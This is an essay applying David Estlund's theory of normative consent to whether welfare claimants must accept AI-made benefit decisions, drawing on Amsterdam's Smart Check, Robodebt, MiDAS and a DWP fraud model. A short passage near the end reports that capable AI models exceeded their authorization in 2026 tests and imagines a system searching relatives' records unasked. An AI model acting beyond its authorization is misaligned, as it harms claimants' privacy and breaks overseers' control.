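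AI delegation would still be faster, especially during the first two years, and probably cheaper. Whether that makes refusing wrong depends partly on who would pay for the alternative. If a tiny tax increase could cover the extra wages, Dana wouldn't be asking much of taxpayers. If the agency could cover them only by cutting payments to other claimants, she would be asking people with very little money to pay for her objection.

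Some American states face a harsher version of this choice. According to Chohlas-Wood, some have considered restricting who can get SNAP benefits or leaving the program altogether because of the new penalties. If a state could keep providing food aid only by using AI, refusing to use it would be much harder to defend. But states are also training staff, rewriting confusing instructions and modernizing their eligibility systems. To claim that AI is the only way, a state would have to show that these measures couldn't do enough.

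### What a duty to accept would require

Hall recommends judging theories of authority partly by whether they can identify changes that would bring people under authority, even if nobody is under it now. The same approach suits AI delegation. For Dana to have a duty to accept it on the grounds Estlund offers, the agency would have to establish four things:

1. The system would bring a serious good in real use, beyond what the best alternative could achieve.
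2. People's acceptance would help to produce that good.
3. There is no adequate way to produce it without asking them to accept the system's authority.
4. The burdens, including the system's mistakes, would fall fairly.

A low average error rate doesn't guarantee that the fourth condition is met. Suppose a tenth of claimants have irregular wages, and the AI system gets 32% of their cases wrong but only 2% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is still 5%. If the officials it replaced got 10% of cases wrong in both groups, people with irregular wages would be more than three times as likely to receive a wrong decision after the switch.

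Estlund doesn't require a state to share burdens perfectly, and thinks a proper and competent effort at fairness may be enough. He also thinks accepting authority is less burdensome than it looks, because its heaviest demands, such as military service, fall on few people. This reasoning is more convincing when everyone has a similar chance of being one of those few. A seasonal worker who knows that most of an AI system's mistakes will affect people like her has a better reason to refuse its decisions than an office worker on a fixed salary.

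Fairness also depends on what happens after a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study using imagined welfare systems, describes one in which AI checks applications within minutes but claimants face substantial barriers to challenging its mistakes. People whose applications were wrongly decided would then bear part of the burden of giving everyone else faster decisions.

An emergency could meet all four conditions. Suppose an earthquake has destroyed the agency's offices and 200,000 families need cash for food. The few remaining officials can't read all the applications, but an AI system can. It assigns each family a time slot at the only open payment centre, giving the earliest slots to those in greatest need. The slots work only if people keep to them. A man who refuses his slot because he hates queueing, and turns up whenever he likes, is a lot like Joe. He probably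 has a duty to accept the slot even if it is an hour later than it should be.

Dana's agency is in a weaker position. It could pay people sooner whether or not she accepted its authority, and with enough staff and good checks it could probably correct nearly as many mistakes while leaving officials in charge. Its best remaining argument is about repayment orders, but it would have to show that many claimants won't pay unless they think they have a duty to, that clearer explanations or an official's confirmation wouldn't persuade them, and that the missing money would have gone to people who needed it.

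## Why better judgment does not by itself give authority

Estlund agrees that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this puts them in charge of anyone. He calls this kind of inference from better judgment to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An agency would make the same inference if it set aside fair shares and compliance gaps and argued that Dana should accept its AI system's decisions because the system decides cases better than its officials do.

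A surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has agreed. Even a better surgeon could not take over without the patient's consent. Medical examples can still make the inference from better judgment to authority look stronger than it is, because most patients do what a good surgeon recommends and nobody sensible would choose a treatment by holding a vote.

Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about money. An investor with an excellent record might manage a reckless friend's savings much better than the friend does, and still not be entitled to manage them. They think accuracy, efficiency and expertise affect how well people use power but don't settle who should have it. On their view, Dana could have a complaint even about an AI system that never made a mistake.

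Accuracy does matter, though. Estlund argues that if fairness were all that gave democracy its authority, we could replace elections with coin flips, since everyone would equally have no influence over the result. He thinks people expect a vote to be at least somewhat better than a coin flip at reaching the right decision. He compares this with a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury gets it wrong, but wouldn't if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and free the innocent. So the agency is right to care about mistakes, but avoiding them isn't enough to give it authority.

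### Which objections count

Estlund thinks better judgment does not give authority without a justification that people can accept. Under his general acceptability requirement, a justification of political power may rely only on claims to which there is no qualified objection. An objection is qualified if it comes from a point of view reasonable enough to defeat a political justification, even if that point of view is mistaken. Suppose Catholicism is true and the pope knows what God wants. Atheists would then be wrong about religion, but the state still couldn't justify coercing them by citing Catholic doctrine.

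Other objections have no weight. A man who believes that his race should rule the others will reject any justification that starts from human equality, and the state doesn't owe him a different one. Estlund also disqualifies people who simply want power over others. He doesn't give a complete list of disqualified objections, so it's debatable where distrust of AI belongs.

Estlund doesn't use "qualified" to mean "reasonable" in the ordinary sense. In his 2011 reply, he points out that people who were reasonable in that sense disagreed about racial and sexual equality not long ago. He doesn't think a justification should have to satisfy those who rejected equality.

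The requirement affects normative consent through step 8, the claim that refusing would be wrong. When Estlund argues that people would have to consent to a democracy, he starts from the great value of just laws, which he thinks can't be denied from any qualified point of view. He also conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could be accepted from every qualified point of view as serving justice better. An agency making the same kind of argument would have to defend Dana's duty to accept the AI system with claims that can't be denied from any qualified point of view. Its argument could fail even if all its claims were true, just as the state can't rely on Catholic doctrine even if Catholicism is true.

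### Copp's and Gaus's complaints

The philosopher David Copp describes this requirement as something like a stipulation, and Gerald Gaus, another critic, calls the argument for it "very modest". Estlund mostly agrees. The requirement is another of his provisional leaps, and he defends it mainly by answering objections.

Copp also thinks the intuitive case for the requirement supports only a weaker version, that every qualified point of view could accept the justification. Estlund requires that none could reject it. The two versions differ when a point of view allows people to either accept or reject a justification. Suppose the agency's justification relies on the claim that its AI system treats claimants fairly, and a claimant who has never thought much about computers could reasonably accept or reject that claim. In her case, the agency would pass Copp's test but fail Estlund's. Many claimants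 are probably like her, so the agency could meet Copp's version much more easily. Estlund replies, fairly, that Copp gives no reason to prefer the weaker version, but he gives little reason to prefer his own.

Estlund also counts any possible qualified objection, whether or not anyone holds it. Even if all million claimants accepted the AI system, a qualified objection that none of them had thought of would defeat the justification. Copp notes that this conflicts with the plausible view that unanimous consent is enough. Estlund accepts the conflict and rejects that view, partly because people may reasonably change their minds later.

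The requirement also applies to itself, which creates a more awkward problem. Copp rejects it, and he seems reasonable. If his objection is qualified, then nobody, including Estlund, may use the requirement in a political justification. Estlund replies that anyone who rejects the correct requirement is disqualified. Copp thinks this is an ad hoc way to save the theory.

Estlund answers with the example of Mary, whose other views are fine but who thinks that anyone who is mistaken about anything does not deserve a justification they could accept. It seems right to disqualify Mary for this view about who is qualified. Estlund concludes that people can be disqualified for being wrong about who is qualified, as they can for being wrong about racial equality.

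This shows Estlund has a reason for the move besides saving his theory. But unlike Mary's view, Copp's isn't extreme. A person could believe that the state owes acceptable justifications to Catholics, atheists and nearly everyone else, and still think Estlund has stated the principle incorrectly. It seems harsh to group that person with Mary. Estlund himself calls these considerations "hardly conclusive".

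The move would also be dangerous if an agency used it, because the agency could write its own definition of a reasonable objection and then disqualify anyone who disputed that definition. Dana could then lose before she had said anything about AI. It would be safer to disqualify objections only when they rest on immoral attitudes or irrational beliefs. Estlund himself appeals to these grounds when discussing whether educated people should have more power.

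### Extra votes for graduates

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people more votes. Estlund considers a version in which each educated person gets three votes and everyone else gets one. This would be a mild form of what he calls epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Education presumably helps people understand politics, so it can seem obvious that the laws would improve.

Estlund replies that having a degree may correlate with more than knowledge. In the past it has correlated with race, gender and religion, so giving graduates more votes would also have given some groups more power than others. The state could correct for this by adjusting the votes until the educated voters matched the whole population in those respects. But people in earlier periods wouldn't have thought to make those corrections. Similarly, educated people may be more likely to have other features, not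 yet identified, that impair their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education.

Several critics, including Copp and Elizabeth Anderson, complained that this lets speculation defeat a justification. Estlund answers that he claims only that nobody has shown the worry about these hidden biases to be unreasonable, given the history of formal education. He isn't asking everyone to believe the biases exist. The history matters because without it, anyone could block any proposal by saying that it might have an unnoticed flaw. He admits that he hasn't specified the standards for qualified objections and that the point isn't conclusive.

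Estlund doesn't apply this argument to AI, but it can be adapted by replacing the educated class with training data and developers. Suppose the agency trains its system on ten years of its officials' decisions. The developers find that officials doubted women's accounts of their living arrangements more often than men's, so they correct for this and for similar biases involving ethnicity and disability. A claimant might still worry about biases that the developers didn't look for. Perhaps officials were slower to believe people who were paid in cash, or who gave very short answers because they found writing difficult. Developers who have salaries and write easily might never think to check for these biases.

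A hidden bias would have to be large to cancel the system's advantage, though. The agency expects 50,000 fewer wrong decisions a year, so the bias would have to cause about 50,000 wrong decisions that the agency's tests missed. This could happen if the same officials decided which answers the tests counted as correct, because the tests would then share the officials' bias. But the better the system appears to be, the more hidden errors the objector has to assume.

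An AI system is also easier to investigate than a voter. If developers suspect that it treats people who are paid in cash unfairly, they can change only the payment method in a case file and run the case again. But the objection is about biases that nobody suspects, and this test doesn't help with those.

### Whether an AI system is anyone's superior

A defender of AI delegation could say that none of this applies to an AI system, because it isn't a citizen. Estlund objects partly to an invidious comparison between supposedly wiser and less wise citizens. If a professor gets three votes and a cleaner gets one, the state has ranked the professor's judgment above the cleaner's. If an AI system decides both their benefit claims, neither has been ranked above the other. The system's better judgment needn't insult them either, just as people aren't insulted that a thermometer measures temperature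 better than they can.

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government organized around algorithms, including systems that only arrange information for officials. He models his criticism of it on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. People choose, build and run the AI system, but Danaher says it should be no comfort if the real power belongs to those who program it, because the threat of algocracy then becomes the threat of epistocracy.

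Somebody at Dana's agency has to decide whether wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a similar choice in predicting which defendants will reoffend, where protecting the public better may mean locking up more people who would not have reoffended. Developers may know how each setting would affect the number of each kind of mistake, but this doesn't make them better than anyone else at deciding which kind is worse. If ten developers decide for a million claimants because they are the experts, their authority again rests on a comparison between citizens.

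So whether the objection returns depends on how much these people decide. They would have fairly little power over claimants if the legislature had chosen the balance between the two kinds of mistakes and they only carried out its choice. Danaher adds that some systems may become too complex for even their designers to understand. It would then be misleading to say that the designers rule over everyone else, but their lack of understanding would still be a concern.

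The officials who decide cases now are also a selected group, and they may have hidden biases too. Yuval Eylon and Jonathan Quong made a similar argument against Estlund, that some objections to democracy's competence are at least as good as the ones he allows against epistocracy. If such worries defeat the AI system's claim to authority, they seem to defeat the officials' claim as well.

The best answer is that the officials' authority is supposed to come from laws made by a legislature that citizens elect and can replace, not from the officials' superior judgment. Where no such law covers the AI system, its better judgment is much of the justification the agency can still offer Dana.

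The system also wouldn't gain authority just because it was no one's superior. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislatures with groups of about 300 citizens, who wouldn't be anyone's superiors either because they would be selected by lot. Each group would make laws on a single subject, such as agriculture, and members would serve for three years. Guerrero thinks they might follow public opinion better than politicians do and make better laws, partly because a member with so little power for so short a time would be a poor investment for a lobbyist.

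Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that if only responsiveness and good results mattered, the case for rule by lot would also support rule by AI. He imagines Landru, a system that learns what people want from surveys and social media and produces policies that nearly everyone prefers to those of politicians. Landru could draw on everyone's opinions and wouldn't need months to learn about agriculture, so it might do better than the citizens chosen by lot in Guerrero's proposal. Slater uses the example to show that public authorization of decisions also matters, though Guerrero doesn't claim that only responsiveness and good results do. An employer can likewise feel wronged if her assistant orders new furniture without asking, even if she would have ordered the same furniture.

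But the public in Slater's story eventually votes in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. The public is then more like an employer who has told her assistant to handle such things from now on. Slater says the assistant then doesn't wrong her, although she may feel that something is missing when other people make her decisions. That is a much weaker complaint. If Dana's elected legislature has authorized the AI system, she can reasonably regret that citizens decide less than they used to, but it is hard to see how this alone could free her from a repayment order.

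### How much people have to understand

Slater thinks people can't authorize a decision unless they are sufficiently informed about it. Danaher also sees opacity as the main problem. He argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that both become harder as governments rely more on algorithms.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books might end up next to kitchen appliances, and a worker has to follow the algorithm's route to find anything. She knows that the arrangement saves space, but she couldn't work out where things are on her own. Danaher thinks a government owes citizens more explanation than this. A tax authority shouldn't just say that its system identifies likely tax evaders. People must be able to examine and criticize the factors the system uses, which may be difficult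 if those factors are trade secrets, if the system learned its own rules from data, or if it depends on many older pieces of software.

Danaher thinks the loss of understanding has to be weighed against the gains, since these systems might be more accurate than officials and perhaps less biased. He therefore doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of them. He also leaves aside Estlund's argument about suspicion of the educated, because he thinks it depends on rule by a stable elite. He seems to set it aside too quickly, since the version of the argument about training data works even if the developers change every year.

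Juries are a problem for a strict rule against opacity. In England and the United States they normally deliberate in private and don't explain their verdicts, yet Estlund treats those verdicts as a model of how a fallible procedure can bind people. Citizens do understand how a trial works, and most could serve on a jury themselves. Perhaps understanding the procedure matters more than understanding each decision.

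Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that the people who govern them are entitled to do so and are following the proper rules. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a man to pick up some litter he didn't drop. The man has no way of telling whether she is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give her authority and failed.

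Dana could be in a similar position when she opens her letter. If nobody outside the agency can find out which rules the AI system applied or who approved them, she has little reason to treat the order as more than a request for money. But Lazar thinks that agencies owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and that they may only need to explain how a system works, not every decision. The agency could therefore meet his requirement with an explanation Dana couldn't follow, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could.

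In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) objects that Danaher's argument is too simple. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. For example, if the agency won't tell Dana why she owes money, it may deprive her of a fair appeal. Human rulers have obligations to the public, but algorithms don't seem to be subject to them in the same way, so Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government apply to algorithms with less force. He thinks critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments, though he doesn't claim that such rule is legitimate.

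This reply is strongest against a system like Landru once no politicians are left in charge. Perhaps an algorithm that nobody controls is like an avalanche, which can destroy a house without breaking any promises to its owner. But Dana is dealing with an agency that chose the AI system, sends out the system's orders and keeps the money. The agency still has its obligations after giving the work to something that has none. Similarly, tenants can still complain to a landlord who installs an automatic lock that keeps shutting them out.

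### Whether Dana's distrust counts

Some objections to AI are clearly disqualified. One claimant might oppose the system because it pays qualified applicants of every race, and another because they believe it controls the weather. But the worry about hidden bias doesn't seem immoral or irrational, especially if the agency has already found several biases that nobody had noticed.

A harder case is someone who thinks that only a human should judge whether she has been honest, however accurate the AI is. She needn't have any false beliefs about how AI works, and there is nothing immoral about wanting a person to listen to her, though many people would find this sentimental. Her view seems closer to the religious views that Estlund protects, even when they are mistaken, than to the views he disqualifies.

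Even so, a qualified objection defeats only justifications that rely on the disputed claim. If the agency argues that its AI system is a better judge of honesty than any official, this claimant can reject that argument. She may have no qualified objection if the agency instead argues that an elected legislature heard people like her, disagreed with them and chose the system by a fair vote. Without this limit, anyone with a reasonable complaint could veto any policy.

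Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that governments can justify the details of automated systems with reasons everyone shares. John Rawls intended such reasons mainly for basic constitutional questions, and reasonable people will disagree about how much bias or risk is acceptable in a particular system. Estlund's approach can avoid some of this difficulty, because people who disagree about the details might still agree on a procedure for settling them. But then the procedure supports the agency's claim to authority, and the system's accuracy is only one thing people consider when they use that procedure.

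Because Estlund counts possible objections, the requirement can also protect Dana when her own reasons are bad. Suppose she refuses only because she dislikes the agency's director. That isn't a qualified objection, but another claimant's worry about hidden bias might be. If that worry defeats the agency's justification, the agency can't use the justification against Dana either, even if it proves that she refused out of spite.

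An official's certainty that Dana is wrong also wouldn't create authority over her. Suppose he reads her letter of protest, decides she is being selfish, and writes in her file that her refusal is null. Under normative consent, a refusal is null only if it is wrong, and his believing that it is wrong doesn't make it wrong. Likewise, the flight attendant couldn't have gained authority over Joe just by having a low opinion of him.

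The official might be right. But if his opinion settled the matter, the agency would be deciding for itself whether it had authority over people who deny that it has any. A court might be able to settle the dispute, but its authority would have to come from something other than the claim that Dana was wrong to refuse.

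## Whether doubts about reliability make refusal reasonable

Dana could refuse because the AI system makes mistakes, but that reason is weak by itself. An authority can make some mistakes and still have authority, and Estlund thinks fallibility alone may not justify refusing to accept its authority.

Officials make mistakes too. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), official error in Britain led to £1.1 billion in overpaid benefits and £1.2 billion in underpaid benefits in 2025–26. Together these were less than 1% of the £311.2 billion spent on benefits and pensions, though that figure doesn't show what share of decisions were wrong. Fraud and claimants' own errors cost far more, and for the 38th year the auditor qualified his opinion on the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts because of fraud and error. Few people would conclude from this that claimants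 may ignore the department's decisions.

So Dana needs a stronger doubt. She might say that she can't tell whether the agency's 5% figure is true, or that the system could go wrong on a scale that officials rarely do.

### What Dana could know

Suppose that the system is as accurate as the agency claims, and that refusing a system that accurate would be wrong. The agency has published the 5% figure but not the tests behind it, and Dana refuses because she doesn't believe the figure.

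Whether she acts wrongly depends on what "wrong" means. Derek Parfit distinguishes several senses in *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the person's beliefs about those facts were true, and in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

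*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the difference with someone who takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. He in fact saved the baby's life, but he acted badly given what he believed.

Dana's refusal is wrong if judged by the facts but not if judged by the evidence, because a bare figure from the organization that wants to use the system is weak evidence. Her beliefs seem to be the wrong test. If they determined whether refusal is wrong, people could escape authority by being gullible. A claimant who thought the system was poisoning the water supply, for example, would do nothing wrong by refusing it.

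Perhaps "wrong" has only one sense, and people apply it to different things, such as all the facts or only the evidence. This idea is surprisingly hard to make sense of, according to the article in The Philosophers' Magazine. For Dana, the distinction between the evidence that exists and the evidence available to her is more useful. If the agency keeps a thorough test report in a locked cabinet, she can't use it. But if the agency publishes the report and she doesn't bother to read it, she can't plead ignorance, any more than Joe could by covering his ears.

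Michael Zimmerman defends a view close to the evidence-relative one. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he argues that a person ought to do something if and only if it is her "prospectively best" option, meaning the one it is morally most reasonable for her to choose. He relies heavily on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a skin complaint that will become permanent if she does nothing. Drug B would partly cure him. Drug A would cure him completely and drug C would kill him, but Jill knows only that one of these two would cure him and the other would kill him.

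Jill should surely prescribe B. Yet she knows that B isn't the best drug for her patient, so if what she ought to do depended only on the facts, she would be choosing something she knew to be wrong. Zimmerman uses this case in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* because simpler ones don't settle the question. A doctor who withholds a single risky drug could say that she doesn't know what she ought to do, but Jill can't say that about B.

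Defenders of the fact-relative view reply that a conscientious person may knowingly do a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. Even if they are right, it would be strange to treat Jill's decision as null because she failed to guess which bottle held the cure. Normative consent would treat Dana's refusal similarly if the facts alone could make it null.

Estlund calls some refusals "wrong" without specifying whether he means wrong given the facts or wrong given the refuser's evidence. His own example fits the second sense better. Suppose the flight attendant is off duty in a tracksuit, and three other passengers are also shouting orders. Only she has the training, but Joe has no way of knowing that. If he follows a confident man in a suit instead, he isn't despicable, and it is much less obvious that she has authority over him without his consent.

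Estlund's general acceptability requirement supports the same conclusion. If the agency can't rely on a true claim that people may reasonably reject, it would be odd to let it rely on a true claim that they have had no chance to assess.

A duty to obey is supposed to guide people through commands, and Dana can't be guided by the system's authority if she can't tell the system apart from one that has no authority. This duty therefore differs from those that people often have without knowing it. For example, a woman may owe a shopkeeper money because he undercharged her and neither of them noticed.

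On the evidence-relative view, if Dana's neighbour is a statistician who has seen the test data, he might be bound by the system while Dana isn't. But an agency can't work out what each claimant has read. A better standard is what a reasonably competent member of the public could find out, which is close to Lazar's standard for whether people can tell who is entitled to govern them. The agency could then publish its tests and so change whether Dana is bound.

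### A fault that affects everyone at once

The agency could test the system honestly and publicly and still miss a hidden fault. Suppose the system gets 5% of cases wrong in a normal year, but each year there is a 5% chance that such a fault raises the error rate to 60%. For example, a new payslip format might make the system read yearly pay as monthly pay.

Weighting each error rate by its probability gives an average of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%, which is higher than the advertised 5% but lower than the officials' 10%. However, the chance of at least one fault year over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In a fault year, the system would make 600,000 wrong decisions, six times as many as the officials.

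| Fault years in ten | Chance | Wrong decisions by the AI system | Wrong decisions by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One | 31.5% | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two or more | 8.6% | 1,600,000 or more | 1,000,000 |

The system would make half as many mistakes as the officials in most decades, slightly more mistakes than the officials in nearly a third, and far more in about one in twelve.

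Someone who cared only about the expected number of mistakes would still choose the AI system. But 600,000 wrong decisions in one year may do more harm than the same number spread over six years. Appeals staff who can handle a normal year's complaints would fall far behind. A claimant who could usually borrow money from her sister might find that her sister's payments have stopped too.

Officials can also all make the same error, perhaps for years, if their training manual misstates the savings limit. But someone among hundreds of officials will probably notice that the results look odd, while identical copies of a program will all make the same mistake.

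The system and the officials do equally well on average when 5% + 55% × *p* = 10%, where *p* is the yearly chance of a fault. That makes *p* about 9%. So which does better could depend on whether the true chance is 5% or 10%, and the agency can't measure that chance by testing the system on old files.

The agency would learn only slowly from its own experience. If the yearly chance of a fault were exactly at the break-even point, the system would still have about a 39% chance of running for ten years without one. The chance of a fault-free record would not fall below 5% until year 32. The agency could learn faster from other places that use the same system, though only if a fault in one of them were also evidence about the agency's own system.

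Shortening faults might be easier. If staff found and fixed the fault after a month, the error rate for that year would be 9.6%, slightly better than the officials' usual rate. The two rates would be equal if the fault lasted about 33 days.

A few officials could notice such a large fault by picking 100 cases at random each month and deciding them again from scratch. They would expect about 5 mistakes in a normal month and about 60 in a month with the fault. This check wouldn't work as well for a fault affecting only one claimant in a hundred, because the sample would contain about one such case.

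Whether Dana can reasonably refuse then depends mostly on whether anyone is checking the system. If the agency checks random cases every month and publishes the results, the possibility of a huge hidden fault is a poor reason to refuse. It is a stronger reason if the agency relies on tests from before the launch, because almost all of its evidence is then about the good years.

### Accepting the system by mistake

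Doubt can also affect consent directly, because a serious mistake can make consent null, as in Estlund's case of the car and the unlicensed driver. If accepting the AI system involved such a mistake, even claimants who said yes wouldn't be bound, and step 2 of Estlund's argument would fail. The agency then couldn't bind Dana by treating her as though she had said yes.

Many mistakes are too small to matter. An error rate of 6% instead of 5% is more like the borrower changing the radio station, while a fault that makes most decisions wrong is more like the missing licence. A single wrong decision needn't involve any mistake about what Dana accepted, since she would have accepted a system that sometimes gets things wrong.

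Ignorance isn't always a mistake. A car's owner might say, "I don't know whether you have a licence, but take it anyway." She would be reckless, but not mistaken. Patients can similarly agree to an experimental treatment after their doctors tell them that nobody knows its long-term effects.

So people can sometimes consent to things that nobody fully understands, as long as they know that nobody does. If the agency admitted it didn't know how often hidden faults would occur, and Dana still accepted, her consent might well bind her. But this admission would weaken step 8, because it is much harder to show that it would be wrong to refuse a system with unknown faults than one with a 5% error rate.

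If the agency instead gave people a false impression of the system, step 2 would be in doubt. Whether someone was mistaken depends on the facts, not on what anyone could have known. An owner who lends her friend a car, assuming he has a licence, does so validly if he has one, even if she never checked.

This helps with a case that the evidence-relative view seems to get wrong. Suppose the published tests look excellent, but a serious fault makes the system get most cases wrong. Given the evidence, it would be wrong for Dana to refuse, so she might appear to be bound by the system. But if she had accepted it, she would have been seriously mistaken about it, and her consent would have been null.

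The table shows how these points combine, assuming that the rest of Estlund's argument works.

| The system | Public evidence | Wrong to refuse, by the facts? | Wrong to refuse, by the evidence? | Would consent have bound Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | Poor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seriously faulty | Good | No | Yes | No |
| Seriously faulty | Poor | No | No | Only if she knew the risk |

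Normative consent can bind someone who refuses to delegate to an AI system only if her refusal is wrong and her consent would have been capable of binding her. Both conditions are clearly met only if the system is sound and the public evidence of its soundness is good. If the system is sound but the evidence is poor, the answer depends on whether Estlund's theory requires the refusal to be wrong given the facts or wrong given the available evidence. The second seems more plausible.

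A defender of the agency could reply that Estlund's definition is about what would follow from valid consent, so a mistake can't arise. But to make Dana's consent to a faulty system valid, we would have to imagine that she knew about the fault. It wouldn't be wrong for her to refuse a system that she knew would make mistakes in most cases.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a system that looked good in tests and then did badly in use. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and sent the riskiest to investigators, who could ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted Smart Check to replace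 the caseworker who did the first screening, not the official who decided the claim, so the delegation to AI was only partial.

The journalists had unusually good access. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city disclosed its code and ran the journalists' tests on real outcomes.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model didn't use nationality, but other characteristics can vary with it.

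The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and most of this difference disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam wrote on a public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.

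In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model flagged more people than before, although the city had wanted to flag fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the pilot that November.

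More than half the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's threshold for flagging people was therefore too low. This would explain part of the failure, and the city could easily have corrected the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance because there were so few applications.

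Caution is also warranted because the journalists saw only totals for each group, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which makes the comparison with staff less certain.

In March 2022, before the city had found the bias in its first model, the Participation Council told it to stop the experiment. The council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, argued that Smart Check affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

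By early 2023, the published evidence seemed to support the city more than the council, though the city abandoned the system within months. The evidence came from the city's own tests on old applications, and no one had used the corrected model on new ones. A careful recipient could have accepted the test results and still wanted to see the pilot before agreeing, even if refusing might have seemed unreasonable at the time.

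The council also refused the pilot, which is harder to defend on grounds of reliability alone, because a pilot is how people find out whether a system is reliable. The council's complaint about rights avoids this problem, because applicants whom the pilot wrongly flagged could face a real investigation. It would be reasonable to ask for more testing without such consequences first.

After the pilot, the city went back to using caseworkers. Its own comparison had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the decision to stop didn't make its welfare system fair. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

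### When the rules are at fault

Critics of automated welfare often cite older scandals, not all of which count against AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to find supposed overpayments. According to The Global Observatory's *Political Machines*, it sent thousands of incorrect debt notices and ran for years before legal challenges revealed its flaws. It ended in a settlement of AU$1.8 billion.

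Robodebt went wrong largely because it spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was properly claiming. A clerk applying the same rule by hand would get the same wrong answer. Automation mattered because it let the government apply the rule to so many people.

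The Dutch childcare benefits affair is less clear-cut, because an algorithm helped choose whom to suspect of fraud but people decided how to treat the suspects. The national government used the algorithm to build risk profiles. Over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

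Michigan's MiDAS system is closer to AI delegation without human review. Gilman writes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that it accused over 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years, without any human involvement. It demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The 93% covers only fraud accusations, not every decision about benefits, but it makes a 60% error rate in a fault year seem less far-fetched.

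Dana can't use Robodebt to show that AI is unreliable. But the agency wants her to accept a whole arrangement, including its rules and appeals. If the rules are bad, she has a reason to refuse whether software or a clerk applies them. Bad rules would also be a reason to distrust the officials, so they count against the switch to automation only if automation makes their effects worse. It might, because a clerk who has to send out many absurd letters may start to question the rules.

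Newer AI models raise another doubt, because developers reported in 2026 that some of their most capable models had exceeded their authorization during tests. Smart Check had little opportunity to do this because it only produced a risk score, but a model that can search databases and plan its own steps has more.

If Dana accepted a system meant to calculate benefits from her file, and it also began searching her relatives' records, it would be doing something she hadn't accepted, and its accuracy wouldn't excuse that. This risk gives her a stronger or weaker reason to refuse depending on what kind of system the agency has bought and what it can access.

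### Evidence that claimants can't see

Agencies sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of a machine-learning model used to detect fraud in requests for advances. These are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25.

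The model was about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. It was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals for checks, but officials were no more likely to refuse the non-UK nationals' requests afterwards. It was also more likely to refer people in some age groups, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department decided to retrain the model but keep using it in the meantime.

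Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The department has also published a transparency record for the model, but it withheld details in 17 fields (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department believes these details could help people commit fraud. That may be true, but withholding them leaves claimants with less information to judge the model by.

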